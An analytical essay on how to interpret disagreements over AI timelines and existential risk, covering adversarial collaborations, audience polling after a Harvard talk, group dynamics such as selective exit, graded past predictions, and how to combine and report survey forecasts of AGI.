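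Clark, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that openness alone doesn't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their theories. A researcher can preregister a study, share all the data and still have picked a measure that was bound to give the desired answer. An opponent who helps choose the measure can object before the study is run. Clark and colleagues want journals to build collaborations between opponents into peer review, because individual researchers are often reluctant to start them.

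Most people who finish a joint study with an opponent are glad they did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 participants, and 27 would take part in another, though 9 of those had reservations. None thought the work was worse than their usual research, and when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. But the survey was sent to 87 people from 18 projects, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

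A joint study can take a lot of time and effort. In Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange, the psychologist Chris Ferguson called it a fantasy that scholars who have tried to destroy each other would spend years working together. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about expert intuition, took six or seven years to produce one paper, and both had to overcome objections from their own camps.

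Ferguson had taken part in a couple of collaborations and thought they worked best between people who like each other and are curious whether they are wrong. If so, the method would help less in a bitter dispute than the published cases suggest. Lee Jussim, who hosted the exchange, mostly accepted Ferguson's point but replied that it is a practical difficulty and not a reason to avoid trying when both sides are willing.

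Opponents who explain away a loss are a more serious problem, because the method exists partly to prevent that. In the survey of participants, nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved enough. Some of these projects may have had no loser, and losers may not have answered the survey. Written predictions let readers see that an excuse came after the result, though they don't stop anyone from making one.

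### Who moved at a Harvard talk

A public event takes much less work than a joint study as a way to try to change minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

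In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher band and 6 chose a lower one.

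| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people and could easily be chance.

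The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison covers only half of them. Those who answered were already far more worried than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 5% on a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. The second survey took place at the event itself, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

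We also can't tell from the results whether people updated well. All 89 heard the same talk, so a shared rise could mean that the talk was better than they expected or that they were easily swayed. The survey does suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who know the arguments, and the public dispute over AI timelines is mostly between people who know them.

### Choosing the question and the people for AI timelines

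For a joint study, opponents need a small disagreement that contributes to their larger one and that data could settle within months. "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" is a poor subject because they would have to wait years for the answer. They should also look early for a way both could be right, as Killingsworth and Kahneman did. For instance, AI might speed up work with checkable answers far more than other work, in which case two forecasters who cite different kinds of task could both have sound evidence.

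Suppose Gita's median for AGI is 2030 and Hugo's is 2046, partly because they disagree about how much AI agents speed up research. They agree on a set of 60 research tasks, and an arbiter randomly assigns half to teams with the latest agents and half to teams without them. Gita predicts that the agents will reduce the time the tasks take by 50%, and Hugo predicts 10%. Hugo writes that he would move his median to 2040 if the reduction is 40% or more, and Gita writes that she would move hers to 2034 if it is below 15%.

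If the saving is 45% and Hugo objects that the tasks were too tidy, he can propose one more round with messier tasks and a new written prediction. Before the first round, the arbiter should ask both to list the assumptions that connect the result to their dates. If the list is long, the study has the same weakness as the consciousness experiments, and they should look for a question that bears more directly on the dates. They also need a tight deadline, since within months newer agents may replace the ones they are testing.

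The best participants have published dated forecasts and can name a result that would make them revise those forecasts. It also helps if others in their camp trust them, because a joint paper commits only the people who sign it. If the leading figures refuse, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* suggests recruiting their less prominent collaborators. These collaborators may be easier to persuade, but the leaders can more easily ignore their conclusions. Organisers should publish how many people declined and why, so that readers don't assume the participants represent the whole camp.

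Participants who still disagree can publish their average next to their separate forecasts. Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, studied 88 teams from the Good Judgment Project and found that a team's average forecast had a smaller error than its typical member's forecast at every stage before the deadline. Some of that advantage comes from the arithmetic of averaging, which won't remove a bias that both opponents share.

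The 2001 rules let the arbiter publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Participants in a timelines study should agree to this at the start and give the arbiter a dated forecast before the study, when it ends and six months later. If Hugo withdraws after a bad result, readers will still have his starting forecast, his prediction and the date he left.

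## Read a debate that has split into hype and sceptic camps

Most readers know the dispute over AI as a quarrel between people who believe the hype and people who don't. Summaries of expert opinion often borrow those labels, which mostly describe tone. A company chief who promises a golden age and a campaigner who expects extinction sound like opposites, but they may give the same date for superintelligence.

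### What the camps claim

Sorting people by claims that events could prove wrong is more useful than sorting them into hype and sceptic camps. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams lists three such claims that the fast-progress camp shares. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

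Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the third. Suppose a forecaster gives the first a 60% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 9%. A journalist could call this person a believer because of the 60% or a sceptic because of the 9%.

People who expect fast progress rely heavily on the loop. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and to make most arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. They also point to trends such as METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate, which Williams notes doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

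The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought large changes, but over decades.

Several people on both sides reject the idea of two camps. Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, meaning that he accepts the direction of the three claims but doubts the speed and scale. In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and "normal technology" teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint essay in Asterisk that November, says AI might beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores reveal little about whether AI can do a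 job, while the AI 2027 team thinks some reveal quite a lot. A reader therefore couldn't use another record score to judge which team was right.

The division is still real for the longer term, where the same people say they disagree wildly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

### A position between the two

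In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) replace the single scale from hype to scepticism with two questions. The first is whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society. The second is whether they take seriously the things that could slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

Many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first question and no to the second. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow the technology. Others answer no to the first and yes to the second, and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how trials could be faster.

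They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They have doubts about recursive self-improvement because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which matters because a rejection in 2026 is weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028.

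The two questions describe people better than the usual labels do. But Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new organisation to work on this position, so they had a reason to present it as neglected. People in the other groups might also not accept their descriptions. None of the four theses that sum up their position includes a date or a probability, so anyone who wants to include them in a summary of timelines would have to ask them for a forecast, such as the chance that AI can do open-ended research by the end of 2028.

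### How departures can harden a group

A mixed group can turn into a camp through selective exit, in which the people who disagree most leave first. Suppose five people meet to discuss AI and put the chance of some milestone at 10%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Their average is 54%, and their estimates span 70 percentage points. The person at 10% gets tired of arguing alone and leaves. The average rises to 65% and the range shrinks to 30 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

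This composition effect also gives the group a new sceptic. The person at 50% used to be 4 points below the average and is now 15 points below it. If they leave too, the remaining three average 70%, with a range of 20 points. If the two who left find other doubters to talk to, there will be two groups, each more uniform than the original.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, named the process after a physics technique that cools trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. He added a second step, in which people who no longer hear moderate objections may push one another toward more extreme views. A commenter on a later post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, credits the political scientist Russell Hardin with proposing the mechanism well before Yudkowsky.

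The arithmetic is certain, but Yudkowsky has little evidence that groups behave this way. He recalls a mailing list where a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list then moved left. He also wanted to explain why cults supposedly often come back stronger after a prophecy fails. His example, in which a doubter is the first to leave, came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

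### The flying-saucer study

*When Prophecy Fails* is about followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue believers beforehand. Festinger and his colleagues secretly joined the group. They reported that when no aliens came, the committed members believed more firmly than ever and began seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

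Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Afterwards it fell apart, and within a year Martin was saying she hadn't really expected a spaceship to collect her.

The group had also come to revere Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry. When the aliens failed to appear, he urged members to admit it, walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin rescued the prophecy only after this, by writing a message explaining that the group's goodness had stopped the flood.

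Kelly also says other studies of failed prophecies mostly found less enthusiasm or recruiting afterwards. Surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that dissolve, so earlier reviewers may have overestimated how often groups survive.

In The Debrief's article on *When Prophecy Fails*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objected that Kelly paid too little attention to the leaders' belief in UFOs, which deepened after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can be right even if the study was flawed. Kelly agrees that Martin and her two closest followers kept believing in alien contact, so the two disagree partly about which belief should count.

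Selective exit may still happen, but the book is no longer good evidence for it. In Kelly's account, nearly everyone left Martin's group and no hardened core remained.

The closest thing to a test of selective exit among AI forecasters is the survey that followed the XPT. Among both superforecasters and AI experts, the more worried people tended to skip it. Their absence made the superforecasters look more sceptical, as we would expect from selective exit, but it made the AI experts look less worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect. Too few people were missing for either result to be firm.

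### People who never move

A few stubborn members can shift a group even if nobody leaves. Suppose that, among the same five people, those at 10% and 80% never change their minds, while the other three each move halfway to the group's average at every meeting. The average at the first meeting is 54%, so the person at 50% moves to 52%, the one at 60% to 57% and the one at 70% to 62%.

The three keep moving until their view equals the group's average, which happens at 45%, halfway between the two who won't move. If the person at 10% has already left, the three stop only at 80%, the view of the other person who won't move.

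| Meetings | The three's average, with both stubborn members | The three's average, after the 10% member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 47% | 75% |

After ten meetings, one departure has made a difference of 28 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. The three are counting the same evidence more than once, a mistake that *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes. The person at 80% may have only one good argument, but the others respond to it again at every meeting.

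Two camps form if people choose whom to listen to. If the person at 50% listens only to the one at 10%, and the other two listen only to the one at 80%, the first will end up at 10% and the other two at 80%.

The model leaves out news, and it depends on people continuing to compromise with someone who never gives way. Committed opponents don't seem to do that. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely moved towards each other in eight weeks. The model may fit newcomers better, since the people at Soares's Harvard talk who had heard least about AI risk moved furthest towards his view.

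### What audiences reward

Audiences can also produce camps by rewarding people who sound certain. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. A post that says so gets 5,000 readers, while a post saying that AGI will arrive by 2030 gets 50,000. Even if the prediction fails and half the readers leave, the writer still has 25,000. A rival might do equally well by saying that AI is a bubble. Readers who see only the popular posts would never see the 30% estimate.

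Vague claims carry even less risk. In August 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *The Problem* that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Nothing that happens by August 2027 can contradict that. The Asterisk essay's claim that none of its co-authors "would be that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 has the same weakness. People who are honestly uncertain often write this way too, but giving probabilities would have let readers score these claims later.

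The evidence that audiences shaped the AI debate in this way consists mostly of impressions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) thought that some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts. But he runs an AI company that many of those people wanted to restrain, and his own forecasts are among the boldest in the field. A better test would be to compare how widely the same person's definite and hedged posts spread.

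### What podcast guests disagree about

If audiences and departures alone explained the split, the two sides' arguments might have little to do with each other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) examined where the arguments conflict. The study used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models split each argument into premises and labelled each one as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. The study then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other speakers and looked for premises that contradicted each other.

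Of the 209 conclusions the models found on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and only 16 were neutral. The table compares what the speakers talked about with what they disagreed about. It counts only root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
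| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers spent much of their time on facts but disagreed more about causes and predictions. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

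The study sorts people by how worried they are, not by how fast they expect progress. One of the optimists' most common arguments was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, so many of them are sceptics in the sense used here. One host also chose all the guests, which may be why so few were neutral.

Another weakness of the method is that it pools eight years of interviews, so it can compare old forecasts with much newer ones. One of its examples on jobs pairs a guest from episode 54 with one from episode 367. Some of the disagreement about forecasts may exist only because people spoke at different times, and might disappear if both spoke today. But the main result is consistent with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose participants also differed mainly in what they expected to happen and why. So when a guest says that AI will or won't transform the economy, the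 most useful follow-up is to ask which step in the other side's argument fails.

### Dated predictions from both sides

Past predictions are a fairer guide than tone if someone collects them from both camps. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. It counted one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the four it counted as misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

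The record looks terrible for enthusiasts, but the site's list is made up of the loudest predictions, and none of the five was a sceptic's claim that AI would fail to do something. A list of sceptics' misses would include the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave the one prediction that came true. Short labels also leave out details that a verdict can depend on, such as how many agents have to join the workforce, so it's better to start from the original wording.

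| Who | Original wording | Early December 2026 | Public revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citing Amodei (March 2025) | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open | Amodei moved his date later in 2025, according to the April 2026 chart of named forecasters |
| Kokotajlo (November 2025) | "strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029" | Open | Yes, and his dates have since moved earlier |
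| Narayanan and Kapoor (November 2025) | The same sentence, in the same essay | Open | No, they still expect slow human and organisational change to set the pace |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist (2022) | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | No date or test to score, though AI has kept improving | The wording never forces one |

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor could sign the same statement because they defined "strong AGI" as AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for that was 2030. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI matching top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so at least one of them can no longer hold the shared view.

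The essay also says that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". In September 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem with a computer-checked proof, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether these results contradict the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows. If they do, both camps were wrong, and their shared prediction failed more than two years before early 2029.

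According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month, and he is the best person to say whether any current assistant qualifies. He and Kapoor once wrote that they didn't discuss recursive self-improvement much because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence, but measuring progress towards it is now first on their research agenda. They may think it likelier than before, or they may only want to test other people's claims.

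Amodei's prediction about code shows that a checkable claim can be a poor measure of progress. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. In an analysis from late 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that this hadn't happened. It also noted that AI was probably writing most of the code Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

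### How to judge Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic defined "powerful AI" as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is hard to test directly. Redwood Research turned this definition into three tasks such AI should be able to do. It should be able to do AI research without human help at least about as fast as people would, take over almost all remote scientific research at a given company in most fields, and take over the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The AI research task is the easiest to check, at least for people inside AI companies, though outsiders may have to wait if the best models stay private.

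Anthropic didn't attach a probability to its prediction. It wrote "we expect" in some statements and "could" in others, so Redwood Research assumed about 50% and gave its own estimate as 6%. Given these numbers, a success should reduce a reader's trust in Redwood Research more than a failure should reduce their trust in Anthropic. A reader who starts out trusting both equally should put 65% of their trust in Redwood Research if the prediction fails, because 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.50) = 0.65. If it comes true, they should put 89% in Anthropic, because 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.06) = 0.89.

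Anthropic also gave few intermediate milestones, so Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, then fully automate their work in December. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast. The two measures may differ a little, but this suggests progress is well behind what Anthropic's date requires. But it is ahead of Redwood Research's own forecast, which had engineers reaching about double speed in early 2027.

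### The people in the middle

The typical surveyed expert belongs to neither camp. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both groups considered early arrival a serious possibility but not a certainty.

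An average can be middling even when most individual views are not. If half a group says 2030 and the other half says 2064, the average is 2047, a date nobody gave. Individual answers to the 2023 survey ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away. Organisers could show whether the answers form two clusters by publishing how many people gave each date.

The way the forecasts moved is better evidence against a simple split. 80,000 Hours compared company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus users and two groups of superforecasters, and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. If the camps were driving each other apart, sceptics' dates should have stayed put or moved later while enthusiasts' dates moved earlier. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus users then moved their dates about two years later, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters also mostly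 moved theirs later. In LEAP, the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed. These changes show that the groups respond to events, but not that they are right, since they could all have reacted to the same misleading news.

Public debate makes moderate views on AI look rarer than they are. People who think AI is useful but not especially important have little reason to write about it every week, and few podcast hosts invite them on.

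Someone who doesn't move may also be right. The person at 10% in the group of five might be the only one who noticed that the milestone requires a robot nobody is close to building. If so, they should stay at 10% however many meetings they attend, and the others would be wrong to treat their departure as a sign that the argument is over. Unlike an entrenched forecaster, they would still move if an event they had named in advance happened. A reader can ask anyone who has never named such an event to name one before the next large batch of evidence arrives.

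## Build a collective AI timeline and keep it current

The forecasts people quote in December 2026 go back four years and concern at least four different milestones. Before combining them, it helps to list when each group answered, which milestone it forecast and how many people took part.

### The main forecasts

80,000 Hours collected the Metaculus figures in the table below and those of two superforecaster groups, one from the XPT and one called Samotsvety. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety gave dates for AGI. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom it had reached through its AI newsletter and social media.

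| Source | Date | Milestone | Who answered | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows progress | A handful of staff | Not given | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, decided by a vote of the panel | At least 264, with the superforecasters | 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
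| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | See above | Not given | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | Nearly 2,000 responses | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 59 | About 2028–2032 for the middle half | About 2032–2037 for the middle half |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | 421 | Not given | 2030 |
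| AI researchers | Late 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2,778 | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Same as Metaculus | A small team | About 2029 | Not given |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Same as Metaculus | 33 | 2048 | Not given |

Only the first row is newer than May. Metaculus updates its figure continuously, so anyone reusing the table should replace that row first. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, but 80,000 Hours still quotes the dates from 2023.

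LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they need converting before you can compare them with the others. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive if it did, and the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which falls halfway between the experts' two dates, at about 2057. This is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions don't have to fit together.

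The table also contains two kinds of spread. LEAP's 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is. The safety leaders' range of 2032 to 2037 shows how much their medians differ, and each leader may be much less certain than that. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. A reader who sees "2032–2037" without an explanation will probably think the group is sure of AGI within about a decade.

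### Which differences come from definitions

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. LEAP's date is decades later than the date for TED-AI, although it should be earlier because LEAP's milestone is easier. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

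News since May doesn't explain these gaps either. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033. LEAP's experts answered within weeks of then and chose a date at least 17 years later for an easier milestone. Metaculus users also gave a much earlier date than LEAP's experts, even though the Metaculus milestone includes robotics. The gaps must come mostly from differences in what the forecasters believe.

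LEAP's question counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panellists agree that it exists. They might take some time to agree, which could account for a little of the difference. The forecast also depends on who is still on the panel. If sceptics leave, the remaining panellists could vote that AGI exists a year or two before the original panel would have. A footnote in the Institute's summary adds to the confusion by describing the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

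Definitions matter far more in the survey of AI researchers. Their 2047 date would be much later if it also reflected their answers about occupations, as AI Impacts recommends.

The last two rows and the Metaculus row share a definition, so you can compare them. The XPT's superforecasters put the 25% date at 2048. A year later, Samotsvety put it at about 2029, and in 2026 Metaculus put it at 2029. ChatGPT came out between the first two forecasts, but Samotsvety's members had also studied AI more closely. Without a matched panel, nobody can say how much of the 19-year gap between those two forecasts is due to each.

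### How near-term forecasts turned out

The long-range forecasts in the table are all still unresolved, but several of these groups also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score the AI Digest survey. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as extinction. The table gives the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025.

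| Measure | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
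| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted two benchmarks well, overestimated one and underestimated two. They were much worse at predicting AI's effects in the world. Revenue was almost double what they forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they forecast. Epoch AI notes that the revenue baseline was out of date when people answered, but thinks most forecasts would still have been too low with a current one.

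LEAP's panellists did worse than the AI Digest's respondents on FrontierMath, the one benchmark where a rough comparison is possible. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI passed 40% a year before then and had reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, more than half a year before Todd made his forecast.

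In Wave 8, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year had occurred within 18 days.

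The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. That is 1.18 doublings, or one about every seven months, which was roughly the trend before 2024. With the four-month doubling time that METR's data have shown since then, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. Todd, who had noticed the faster trend, forecast 6. The experts may have expected the old trend to return, which was a reasonable guess a year earlier but harder to defend by spring 2026.

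### What this justifies in weighting people

These results support giving more weight to people who follow AI closely when the question is about next year's benchmarks, but they don't support favoring people who expect AGI soon. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

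People can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so another correct benchmark forecast from either of them would be little evidence of whose AGI date is better.

The choice of weights is therefore mostly a matter of judgment, and it changes the average a lot. Suppose LEAP's experts give a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2033, Metaculus gives 50% and the AI Futures Project gives 80%. The 15% and 80% are guesses consistent with those two groups' published dates. Equal weights produce an average of 48%. The average falls to 35% if LEAP gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, and rises to 61% if the AI Futures Project gets the 60% instead. The track records so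 far don't rule out any of these choices, so I would print the three forecasts and leave out the average.

Treating several methods from one team as several forecasters would also be a mistake. In November, Lifland and colleagues used at least half a dozen methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One version of their main model gave February 2027, an extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of how much AI speeds up staff gave mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods depend on what METR or Anthropic reported about Anthropic's own work, so errors in those reports would make several of the dates wrong together.

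### A model report

An organiser with access to individual answers can publish much more than a median. Imagine a panel of 40 people who all estimated, in December 2025, the chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2035. A year later, 30 of them answer again and 10 don't. The organiser could report this:

| Item | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Latest answers | 13 people say 5–20%, 4 say 30–55%, and 13 say 60–85% |
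| Median of the latest answers | 45% |
| Change among the same 30 people since December 2025 | Median up from 40% to 45%; 19 people rose, 8 stayed put and 3 fell |
| Silent members | 10, of whom 6 last answered 12 months ago and 4 last answered 6 months ago |
| Their last answers | 8 said 5–15%, and 2 said 70% |
| Median of all 40 if the silent members haven't moved | 20% |
| The same, if the 8 low answers have doubled | 30% |
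| The same, if the silent members now think like the rest | 45% |
| The same, with no assumption about the silent members | 15–65% |

In December 2025, the median answer among all 40 people was 15%. An organiser who published only medians would have reported a rise to 45% in a year. But among the people who answered both times, the median rose by only 5 points. Most of the apparent rise happened because eight doubters stopped answering.

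The median is sensitive because the panel has two clusters with hardly anyone between them. A few departures from the lower cluster are enough to move it into the gap. Nobody on the panel said 45%, so the organiser should lead with the three groups and explain what people in each believe. The row with no assumption is useful despite its wide range, because it shows how much the result depends on guesses about the people who left.

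For the real forecasts of late 2026, several of these rows would be blank, because LEAP's summaries don't give the last answers of people who have left and Metaculus's crowd figure mixes people who come and go. A short version might read:

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. Since summer 2025, panellists who answered twice had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. In February, Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. In November, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a more demanding milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. The LEAP and Metaculus figures are older than METR's report.

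### What silence costs

The most direct harm when forecasters stop updating publicly is a biased central estimate. For AI risk, the only measurement of this bias comes from the XPT's follow-up survey, where the people missing from it had tended to give higher estimates. We can still only infer whether people who leave the wider debate differ from those who stay.

If forecasters at one end of the range are the first to stop updating, opinion will also look more uniform than it is, though nobody has shown that this has happened to a panel of AI forecasters. There is better evidence that a range of forecasts can go out of date, since any range that included Kokotajlo's August forecast for TED-AI was wrong by November.

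Forecasters who update privately are also harder to score, because a later scorer can grade only the number they published. Some forecasters must be doing this, but we can't count how many because private updates leave no record.

An otherwise careful review by 80,000 Hours shows how readers could take old numbers as current. Its text gives Metaculus' 25% date as 2029, as of February 2026, while its summary table still gives 2027, from January 2025. The table is dated, so attentive readers can spot the difference, but anyone who copies the row without its date will pass on a forecast that the same page has already updated. Stale AI forecasts could plausibly lead to bad policy decisions, but that is an inference, and I know of no study that traces such a decision to one.

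### Remedies for silence

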